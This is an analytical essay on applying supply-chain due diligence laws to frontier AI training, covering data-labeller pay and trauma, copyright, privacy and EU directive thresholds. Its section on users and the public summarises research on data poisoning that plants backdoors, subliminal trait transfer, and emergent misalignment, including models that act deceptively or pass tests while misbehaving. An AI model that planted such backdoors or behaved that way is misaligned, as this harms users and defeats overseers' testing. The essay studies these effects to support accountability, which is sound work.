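# Supply-chain due diligence laws as a template for training pipeline transparency

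## Due diligence laws and the training of frontier models

Supply-chain due diligence laws require large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers, correct it, and report on it. France passed such a law in 2017, Germany in 2021 and the European Union in 2024, mainly with factories, farms and mines in mind. AI companies have suppliers too. A frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, depends on text and images that millions of people produced, and on workers who write, rank and check examples for it. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, examined more than a dozen enacted and pending due diligence laws and concluded that some already apply to AI companies, with notable gaps.

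### What due diligence means

In human rights policy, due diligence concerns the risks a business poses to other people, rather than the risks a buyer faces in acquiring a company. This usage comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles, which are not legally binding, describe an ongoing process in which a business assesses the harm it does or might do, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked, and tells outsiders about it. Under the Principles, a company should repeat the assessment before a new activity or major decision, such as a product launch, and periodically after that.

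Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibilities depend on its connection to the harm. A developer that makes its own staff review violent images without support causes the harm and has to stop. A developer that sets a contractor a deadline it can meet only through unpaid overtime contributes to the harm. It has to end its own part and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the contractor's practices, to reduce the rest. If the contractor cheats its workers without pressure from the developer, the harm is still "directly linked" to the developer's product. The developer should use what leverage it has, try to gain more (by joining with other customers, for instance), and consider ending the contract if that fails, after weighing how that would affect the workers. A company has to provide remedy only for harm that it caused or contributed to.

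Two limits in the Principles are important for transparency. A company with very many suppliers need not examine them all; it may identify the general areas where the risk is greatest and begin with the most severe harm, or with harm that delay would make irreversible. It should publish enough for outsiders to judge its response, while respecting "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality". The commentary mentions independent verification only as something that can make a report more credible.

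In its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct, the OECD (2018), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, arranged the process in six steps:

1. Embed responsible business conduct in policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts, the guidance's term for harm to people or the environment.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate those impacts.
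4. Track implementation and results.
5. Communicate how the company addresses the impacts.
6. Provide for remedy, or cooperate in it, where appropriate.

A developer doing due diligence on a labelling vendor, a company that supplies people to write, label, rank or check training data, would put pay and safety terms into its purchasing policy. It would find out which projects expose workers to disturbing material, and shorten the shifts on those projects or pay for counselling. Some months later, it would ask the workers whether conditions had improved. It would also publish an account of all these steps and help compensate anyone its own demands had already harmed.

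### From voluntary standard to statute

The French bill followed the collapse in April 2013 of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh where factories made clothes for Western brands. More than 1,100 people died. Parliament did not pass the bill until 2017. According to the French Treasury's *New law on the duty of vigilance of parent companies* (2017), joint-stock companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries, must draw up, implement and publish a vigilance plan. The law relies on outsiders to enforce it. According to the UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, any interested party can put a company on formal notice and, after three months without a response, ask a court to order compliance, possibly with penalty payments. A company that neglects the duty may also have to pay for the resulting damage.

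A federal regulator, BAFA, supervises Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG), which dates from July 2021 and took effect in January 2023. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany and a headquarters or registered branch there. They must analyse risks, publish a policy statement, take preventive and remedial measures, set up a grievance mechanism and file annual reports with BAFA.

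Freshfields calls the French and German laws a blueprint for the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), which entered into force in July 2024. The directive requires member states to pass national laws that extend a company's duty over its "chain of activities", the suppliers and distributors that the directive covers. The EU cut it back before any company had to comply. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), commonly called Omnibus I, limits the duty to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover and postpones it to July 2029. Companies in scope first do a scoping exercise using information reasonably available to them, which generally rules out questioning business partners. They then assess in depth the areas where harm looks most likely and most severe. Under the amending act's explanatory recitals, a company that took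 appropriate measures but still missed a harm should not be penalised for it. The directive therefore requires effort, and a company can comply fully without having seen its whole supply chain.

The retreat extends beyond thresholds to liability and enforcement. In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) points out that the revision removed the article requiring member states to let victims sue for damages, and urges them to provide for such claims anyway. In Germany, the economics ministry told BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations, and BAFA's online reporting form went offline that November, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). The governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to adopt the narrowed EU rules unchanged, according to van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026). In August,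 ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that the German Act was still in force, with no vote yet on a bill to amend it. It also reported that only 38 of the 101 posts planned for BAFA's supply-chain department went to supply-chain checks, a figure the ministry conceded.

Anyone drafting rules based on these laws in late 2026 is therefore using a model in political trouble. White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* concludes that the EU package greatly narrows the scope without changing the direction. That seems right for the text of the directive, which keeps the sequence of identifying, addressing, monitoring and reporting harm. The German case is more worrying because it shows how little a duty can amount to while it is still law.

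### Reporting, acting and proving origin

The OECD's *Mapping social and environmental due diligence legislation* compares 21 supply-chain laws and sorts them into disclosure measures, due diligence conduct measures, and product and market-based measures. A University of Nottingham report on options for British law uses nearly the same categories, with import bans in place of the broader product and market-based category.

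Disclosure laws require little more than a statement. Under the UK Modern Slavery Act of 2015, companies with an annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish the steps they are taking against slavery in their supply chains. A company that has taken no steps can comply by saying so. California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 likewise requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose their efforts against slavery and trafficking, but doesn't require them to make any. The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, objects that the OECD guidance, which the British government has endorsed, recommends much more than publishing statements.

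Conduct laws, such as the French, German and EU due diligence laws, require a company to act and then to report. The OECD describes the test as whether a company takes appropriate and proportionate measures and makes progress over time against targets, and notes that companies have wide discretion over what is appropriate. The laws do not require a supply chain free of harm. This discretion makes the duty adaptable to industries its drafters did not have in mind, but it also makes it hard for regulators and companies to judge what is good enough.

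Product laws apply to the goods themselves. Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bars imports made with forced labour, and the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 presumes forced labour in anything from China's Xinjiang region until the importer proves otherwise. Bloomberg Law's *Global Forced Labor Import Restrictions* compares the American rules with those of five other jurisdictions. The EU's Forced Labour Regulation prohibits both selling such products in the EU and exporting them from it. Grant Thornton's *From soft law to hard law* contrasts the regulation with disclosure-based compliance. Some product laws require a company to show no risk, or a negligible one, on a single named issue. The company has to trace the product back to do that, so product laws directly or indirectly require more traceability than general due diligence laws do.

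The choice of category also affects the people at the far end of the chain. The OECD observes that a company may drop a supplier to comply with a product law, while under a conduct law it is expected to stay and help remedy the harm. Remedy is the step that the 21 laws include least often. According to ERI's *OECD Responsible Business Outlook 2026*, a summary of an OECD report, 84% of OECD countries have rules on social or environmental due diligence, but only 8% of companies say they engage with stakeholders specifically on human rights, which suggests that practice is far behind the law.

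### How developers train a frontier model

A training pipeline is the series of steps that produces a model, from collecting data to the last round of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected dataset or on feedback). Developers repeat steps and run some in parallel, but they usually follow roughly the order below.

Most training text comes from the public web. Developers collect it with their own crawlers, which are programs that save a copy of a page and follow its links to further pages, or they download the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away copies of billions of pages. The suppliers are anyone who has put something online, including newspapers, forum members, programmers and hobbyists, and almost none of them has a contract with the developer. A site owner can post terms of use and can ask specific crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but a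 crawler can ignore that request.

Developers license other material from news publishers, picture agencies and forum operators, usually on confidential terms. The licensor is often not the author. A forum operator, for example, licenses posts that its members wrote, and the members may learn of the sale from the press. Developers may also train on what their own users type, upload and rate. These users have a contract with the developer only in the sense that they accepted its standard terms, perhaps with a setting for opting out, and a company would be unlikely to list them as suppliers.

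Next, the data is filtered. Software deletes duplicates, spam and pages in unwanted languages, and classifiers, small models trained for sorting, score the rest for quality and harmful content. The developer's engineers do most of this in-house, but classifiers need examples that people have already labelled, and that work can be grim. Johnston recalls the criticism of OpenAI in 2023, after reports that workers in Kenya paid less than $2 an hour had processed violent and psychologically harmful text to train ChatGPT. They worked for an outsourcing firm, so OpenAI had a contract with the firm, and the firm had one with each worker.

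In pretraining, the developer feeds the filtered text through a neural network, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the text and adjusts the network's parameters, billions of numbers or more, to give the actual continuation a higher probability next time. Chip makers and cloud companies enter the supply chain at this stage, under large commercial contracts, but no new data suppliers do. Pretraining also blends the sources together. An inspector can take the wiring harness out of a car and read its label, but a trained model holds no list of the documents behind it. Researchers can sometimes make a model reproduce a passage from its training data, but nobody can reconstruct the full inventory that way, so the record has to exist before pretraining starts.

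A pretrained model continues text and is not yet much good at answering questions. To change that, developers collect demonstrations, in which people write model answers to sample requests, and rankings, in which people compare several answers from the model and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to imitate the choices. In the standard method it gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

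P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The people who make the comparisons are data workers, a term that covers employees, contractors and those paid by the task. They range from crowdworkers to physicians and lawyers. Contracts exist all along this part of the chain: the developer signs with a labelling vendor, the vendor perhaps with a subcontractor, and the worker accepts an employment contract or the terms of an online platform. Of all the steps, this one most resembles a garment brand's dealings with its factories.

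Reinforcement learning uses such scores. The model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be the reward model, which is based on the judgements of data workers. It may also be a program that runs the model's code against tests or checks a sum, or another AI model following written instructions. Developers write some of the practice tasks themselves. They buy others, and simulated software for the model to operate, from specialist firms under ordinary commercial contracts.

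Synthetic data is training data produced by a model. A developer may have an existing model rewrite web pages, invent exercises with solutions, or generate demonstrations that people used to write. A developer that uses its own model has no outside supplier or contract at this step, while one that uses another company's model is subject to that company's terms of service, which commonly forbid using the output to build a competitor. In both cases, the human work is further back in the supply chain, in whatever went into the model that generated the data.

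A finished model can be the starting point for another developer's model. Developers make these derived models by fine-tuning a model whose parameters are available for download, or by training a new model on another's outputs. A download usually comes with a standard licence, but the parties do not negotiate, and the original developer may never know who has used its work. All the earlier data and labour affect the derived model, but its maker typically has only the records that the original developer chose to publish.

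### Where the duty meets the pipeline

Johnston notes that AI companies appear to regard harm in the earlier stages of development as outside their ethical and legal responsibility. The Guiding Principles give that view little support, because they cover harm through a company's own activities as well as through its business relationships. A developer that sends out a crawler is acting for itself, whether or not a contract is involved. The Principles fit labelling vendors even more closely, since the buyer has leverage, the workers are identifiable, and the kind of harm is familiar. The OECD evidently thinks the due diligence process can be applied to AI. G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD* reports that the OECD published voluntary due diligence guidance for AI in February 2026, and that the guidance covers data sourcing.

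Applying due diligence laws to model training raises several difficulties. Johnston observes that many existing laws concern physical goods and cover services poorly. Conduct laws require a company to find and reduce harm and to publish an account of that effort. An inventory of datasets, vendors and fine-tuning runs is closer to the traceability that product laws require, but those laws rely on a shipment that an official can hold at the border. Due diligence also lets a company look hardest where it expects harm, whereas someone who wants to know what went into a model may want the whole record, including the parts where nobody suspected a problem.

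## Choosing the harms to address

A due diligence law has to name the adverse impacts that a company must look for. A law on training frontier models could name harm to data workers, to people whose writing, images or personal details developers use, and to users and the public when a flaw in training makes a model misbehave. One law could cover all three, but they call for different evidence and corrections.

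Johnston separates upstream harm, which occurs while a company is developing an AI system, from downstream harm, which results from the system's use, and thinks existing trade, environmental and labour laws have more potential to address upstream harm. An underpaid labeller and an author whose book a developer copied without permission both suffer upstream harm. A training flaw doesn't fit either category neatly, because it arises during development but hurts people when the system is used. Johnston also counts carbon emissions from training and abuses in the mining of minerals for chips as upstream harms, but records of datasets and labelling vendors wouldn't help address those.

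### Data workers

The best-known case is the data labelling that workers in Kenya began doing for ChatGPT in 2021. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labels on descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. It used the labels to train a detector that it later built into ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the roughly three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama cancelled the project in February 2022, eight months early.

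The companies dispute parts of this account. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70 and that workers earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. The workers described counselling as rare and unhelpful, but Sama said therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. It also said its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. Under a due diligence law, OpenAI would have had to check whether that understanding was correct.

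Four interviews at one firm cannot show how common such conditions are. Later surveys are broader but still small. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time.

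*Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from a survey of 57 workers in Kenya. WageIndicator, a wage-research organisation, reached them with help from the Data Labelers Association, a local workers' group. In the month before the survey, women earned about 21,850 Kenyan shillings from their main platform or employer, and men earned about 26,100 (roughly $200). The women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work in a month. Six in ten respondents called the work mentally exhausting. Nine in ten were worried about their future, but respondents volunteered during a wave of layoffs, which probably affected their answers on job security.

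The extent of underpayment in the Kenyan figures also depends heavily on how it is defined. Among the respondents, 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage covers data work there. WageIndicator also calculates a "living tariff", which adds the costs that self-employed workers bear, such as internet access and electricity. Two in ten men and no women earned that much. Under a law that used the legal minimum as its test, most of these people would count as adequately paid.

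An average wage for the whole industry would mean little. An account of interviews published by ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that specialists in rich countries earned A$400 to A$800 an hour, while people doing general tasks normally received A$6 a day or less. Many of those general tasks involved images for drones and self-driving cars. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* provides evidence closer to frontier models, drawing on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors, nearly all of whom had helped to train language models. It likens the way platforms push down wages to practices elsewhere in the gig economy.

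Employment status affects pay too. Scale AI, a San Francisco labelling company, has long treated the people on its platforms as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime under California law. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, one of them sued in December 2024, alleging that the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay when a task took longer than estimated. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement for people who worked for it in California between December 2020 and February 2026, and a court has given preliminary approval. The allegations remain unproven, and King & Siegel represents workers in such cases. A due diligence duty would at least avoid the argument over status if it defined data workers to include contractors.

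Distressing material is harder to deal with than low pay. Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) describes labellers and moderators who review images of rape, murder and child abuse for eight to twelve hours a day, without adequate breaks or mental health support. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* covers a January 2025 case in which six contractors alleged severe psychological harm from "often traumatic" content on Outlier, a Scale AI platform. A garment factory can replace a dangerous chemical, but a developer that wants software to recognise descriptions of abuse needs examples, and somebody usually has to read some of them. Through due diligence, companies could limit the hours spent on this work, pay for treatment and let people refuse. Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights* argues more generally that companies will have to adapt traditional supply-chain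 tools carefully to work that causes psychological harm.

Secrecy among employers and buyers makes all of this harder to check. A worker named Fuentes told AFP (2025) that one employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but she could not name the employer because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. AFP calls such agreements common in the industry. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO. Silva found that Amazon screens the labelling vendors on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no indication that the screening covers labour conditions. Amazon replied that its supply chain standards, which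 require safe working conditions, apply to all suppliers.

Workers can also lose their income quickly. In November 2025 the labelling company Mercor ended a project and offered people a new one at $16 an hour. A contractor who had worked on both told Business Insider that the tasks were the same "but for $5 less an hour". Silva describes an earlier case at Appen, another labelling company. Its American workers on a Google project had organised and won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract, saying it wanted to improve efficiency.

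Sama's later history shows what can happen when a buyer leaves. In March 2026 Meta paused its work with the firm after allegations that Sama's workers had to view private footage from Meta's smart glasses, and then ended the contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the work. The laid-off staff got six days' notice, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026), and TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that the company promised counselling and help with the transition. By November, Sama was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors described in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). A drafter should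 assume that some vendors will close, and that their payroll records and any money for compensation will be lost.

### People whose data developers use

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* (2025) reports that John Carreyrou and five other writers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta in December 2025 for training on copyrighted books without permission. In such a dispute, a court may judge how a developer obtained a book differently from the act of training on it. A copy from a bookshop and a copy from a pirate site can put identical text into a dataset. Nobody can then tell from the text, let alone from the trained model, which copy the developer used, so only a record of the acquisition could settle the question.

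Privacy raises a different problem, since a developer can obtain personal data with the agreement of whoever holds it and still harm the person it describes. A crawler copies home addresses and accounts of illnesses along with everything else on a page, and the person they describe may not have put them there. Developers also collect data from their own employees. IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reports that Meta paused an AI-training programme in June, after employees objected to its collection of their workplace data. Those employees knew about the programme and could protest, but most people whose details are in a web archive do not know that a developer has downloaded it.

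Images of child sexual abuse are the most serious case. A crawler that collects pictures indiscriminately can pick them up, and each copy wrongs the child again. Since possessing such images is a crime in most countries, a developer has to screen a source before storing it, and an outside auditor cannot inspect the dataset just by asking for a copy.

Data workers may belong to this group too. In October, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covered accusations that Scale AI spies on the people who train AI through its platform. The privacy group noyb had filed five complaints under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, over third-party tracking, biometric identity checks and unanswered requests for access to personal data. In *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published an analysis written by ChatGPT that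 rates the evidence on tracking and unanswered requests as compelling but says the claim of unlawful biometric processing needs further investigation. In the smart-glasses allegations, a single task may have harmed both groups. According to Shopifreaks, Sama's workers had to watch footage of users in bathrooms and during sexual activity.

The evidence here consists mostly of legal claims. Unions and researchers have surveyed data workers, but nobody has surveyed this group. The group is enormous, and the harm ranges from a few unpaid cents to the exposure of a medical history. Due diligence normally involves talking to those at risk. A developer can talk to a vendor's staff in Nairobi, but it cannot talk to everyone on the web, and could at best consult organisations that represent authors, patients or children.

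### Users and the public

Some flaws enter a model through its training data and appear only when the model is in use. An attacker may plant them, which researchers call data poisoning. The usual aim is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger, such as a phrase, appears in a request. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

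Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used a harmless backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

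That percentage is a problem for any law that relies on spot checks. The poisoned documents contained about 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. If ordinary documents are about as long, the dataset holds some 155 million of them, and the chance that a random sample of s documents includes at least one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)^s

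A sample of 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned one. An inspector who wanted a 95% chance would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents, and would still have to recognise the poisoned one. Software can scan every document and would probably detect pages of gibberish, but an attacker with a subtler aim could write text that looks ordinary.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. They mention that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have done less work on how practical this is than on how practical it is to tamper with web pages.

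The results may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger than the 13 billion parameters tested. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The study does not estimate how often people attempt such attacks. It does undermine the idea that size makes a dataset safe, and it gives developers a reason to record where each part of a dataset came from. With those records, someone who finds a poisoned page can look for others from the same source and identify the models trained on them.

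A model can also pick up a flaw from another model, without an attacker. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a "teacher" model is instructed to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then generates unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes picks up the obsession, though nothing in them refers to cats. Filtering the data for objectionable content would remove nothing, so it is more useful to know which model produced the numbers.

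Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's online service, and also in a smaller open model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a follow-up paper, complicates this finding by attributing the effect to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk depends on the training method as well as the teacher, and a provenance record that named only the teacher would be incomplete. The paper concentrates on models with downloadable parameters because OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure, so even researchers investigating a known hazard could not find out how a commercial service trains its models.

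Emergent misalignment can arise without an attacker or a second model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in areas unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. An inspector who examined only the code might therefore reach the same verdict on both insecure datasets, because they differ in the requests that accompany the code.

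Estimates of how common the effect is vary widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and the cases were concentrated among models above 200 billion parameters. Yet in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Part of the discrepancy may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured effect changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers, and notes that the cause remains contested.

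The remedies are similarly uncertain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong runs that were better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. Both results could hold if early stopping works by leaving the task slightly unlearned. Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict a model's score after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand, so the starting model matters as well as the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that some remedies only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

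Drafters can expect an investigator to want to know the dataset, the starting model, the training settings and the point at which training stopped. Developers cannot yet rely on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. *Follow the Gradient* tests whether a misaligned model's harmful answers leave a mathematical trace that matches the training examples behind them, but this is still a research question.

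### What the choice changes

Due diligence laws fit data workers best. They only partly cover people whose data developers use, mainly where the use infringes a recognised human right such as privacy. They do not mention users harmed by flaws introduced in training.

The choice of harms also matters when a company ranks its risks by severity and likelihood. A company can judge the likelihood of underpayment at a labelling vendor from payslips and interviews. Nobody has a good estimate of the likelihood of a successful poisoning attack on a frontier model, so one developer could rank it first because the consequences might be terrible, and another could rank it last because it knows of no case in its own data. A regulator would struggle to call either ranking unreasonable.

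A narrow list can also push harm from one group to another. Suppose a law covers only data workers. A developer could replace human demonstrations with synthetic data from an older model and truthfully report that fewer people were reading disturbing text. But its new model would then depend more on the older model's traits, which the law would not require the developer to disclose. Conversely, a law that covers only safety might lead a developer to hire thousands of people to search its data for poisoned examples, on the same terms as the workers in Nairobi.

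The corrections also differ from harm to harm. A developer can address low pay through its contracts, by paying a vendor more and checking that the money reaches the workers. It can delete a pirated book from its dataset, but the model already trained on the book remains. After finding a poisoned document, it may have to retrain the model or restrict the model's use until it knows more. Under a conduct law, what counts as an "appropriate" measure depends heavily on which of these problems the law is meant to address.

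### Testing the case for one set of records

Several writers argue that protecting workers and protecting the public are much the same task. In *Just don't look*, a commentary on the EU's retreat from its supply-chain rules, Schöne contends that poorly paid and poorly trained labellers will do little to resist an intelligence service that tries to tamper with their work, so proof of a clean supply chain serves security as well as morality. Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations, holds that unfair treatment of data workers undermines the safety and quality of the resulting systems. Runyon argues in *Human layer of AI* that long hours and distressing content lead to stress and burnout, which make the data worse.

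This is plausible, and the American survey gives it some support. In that survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short for accurate work. But these are workers' own reports, and the survey did not measure errors in the data. Good conditions also don't guarantee safe data. A well-paid expert could accept a bribe, a developer's own engineers could assemble the dataset that produces emergent misalignment, and poisoned web pages may involve no data workers.

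Runyon's list of what a buyer should document includes the layers of subcontractors, the wage structure, safeguards against harmful content, and the buyer's own deadlines and payment terms. The table lists records like these alongside others a developer might keep, and shows what each could do for the three groups.

| Record | Data workers | People whose data developers use | Users and the public |
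|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and subcontractors behind each batch of data | Shows where to check conditions | Shows who handled personal data | Shows which other batches to check after a fault |
| Pay, hours and exposure to distressing content | Essential | No direct use | Weak evidence about data quality |
| How and when the developer obtained each source | Little use | Essential | Helps to trace poisoned documents |
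| Model that generated synthetic data | Useful only if the record continues back to that model's workers | Useful only if the record continues back to that model's sources | Needed to look for inherited traits |
| Starting model, fine-tuning data and settings | No direct use | Shows which models used the data | Needed to investigate emergent misalignment |

The vendor record is useful to every group, but most of the other records serve one group far better than the rest. Some would help one group while harming another. A developer investigating poisoning would want to know who wrote each example. Keeping that information for years, and checking identities well enough to trust it, would require the kind of monitoring that noyb is challenging at Scale AI. All four of Perrigo's interviewees in 2023 asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods, and a record that linked every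 task to a name would make it easier to punish people like them.

Retaining training data causes a similar conflict. An investigator examining a model's behaviour wants the original data kept unchanged, but a person whose medical history is in the data wants the developer to delete that history. The developer could delete the text and keep a description of its source, which would protect the person but leave the investigator with less to examine.

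A single index seems feasible if the law does not require it to hold everything. Each batch of data would have an identifier linked to its source, the date of acquisition, the vendor or model that produced it, and the training runs that used it. Pay records, licences and test results could carry the same identifier but be kept separately, under their own rules on access and deletion. For the 2021 contracts in Kenya, such an index would have linked the labelled passages to Sama, the websites they came from and the detector they trained. It would not have shown that a junior labeller took home $1.32 an hour unless the law had also required OpenAI to find out about pay.

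## Testing what due diligence laws already cover

A due diligence law can make OpenAI find out what a labelling vendor in Nairobi pays its workers only if it covers OpenAI as a company, the vendor's work as an activity, and low pay as a harm. Most existing laws do not cover OpenAI. The CSDDD probably meets all three conditions, but companies do not have to follow it until July 2029, and it can cover an American developer but not a European one of the same size.

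### Company size under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), the CSDDD, has separate tests for European and foreign companies. Since Omnibus I amended it, the directive applies to a company formed under the law of a member state if it has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide net turnover above €1.5 billion. It applies to a company formed elsewhere if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many employees it has. Either kind of company must meet its test in two consecutive financial years. A parent company that does not meet the test on its own is still covered if its group as a whole does.

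The directive also applies to some smaller companies that earn royalties from franchises or licences, but only if the agreements create a common identity and uniform business methods. These conditions fit a fast-food chain better than a developer that licenses its model.

Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary national laws, and companies must follow those laws from 26 July 2029. Companies must publish an annual statement for financial years starting in 2030 or later, so a developer whose financial year matches the calendar year may publish nothing before 2031. Companies must reassess their measures at least every five years, and sooner after a significant change, which would presumably include training a new frontier model.

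For a foreign company, the relevant turnover is that of the year before its last financial year. A supervisor applying the test in July 2029 would therefore probably look at 2026 and 2027, which makes current revenue figures more than a curiosity. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the threshold is $1.725 billion. If a developer's annual revenue is R billion dollars, the share of it that comes from the EU has to exceed

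1.725 / R

The figures for Google and Microsoft below come from annual reports that Johnston cites. OpenAI's revenue figure comes from an audited statement that leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and that the *Financial Times* verified, as reported in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors newsletter). Anthropic's total is the sum of three quarters. *How Anthropic makes money* (Morningstar) puts the first at $4.73 billion and the second at more than $11.5 billion, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for the third.

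| Developer | Revenue | EU share needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $102 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 2024 | 1.7% |
| Microsoft | $211 billion worldwide, from its 2024 annual report | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion worldwide, 2025 | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | $33.2 billion worldwide, January to September 2026 | 5.2% |

Google and Microsoft pass easily. OpenAI is less certain to pass based on its 2025 revenue, but 2025 probably won't count, and any growth since then lowers the share it needs.

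Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the state of incorporation, so the test for foreign companies applies. Even if Anthropic sold nothing in the last quarter of 2026, it would meet the threshold for the year if 5.2% of its revenue came from the EU. Third-quarter revenue alone would be enough if slightly more than a tenth of it came from the EU. If Anthropic earned revenue at the third-quarter rate for a whole year, the necessary share would fall to 2.5%. An exchange rate of $1.05 or $1.25 per euro would change the 5.2% figure by less than half a percentage point.

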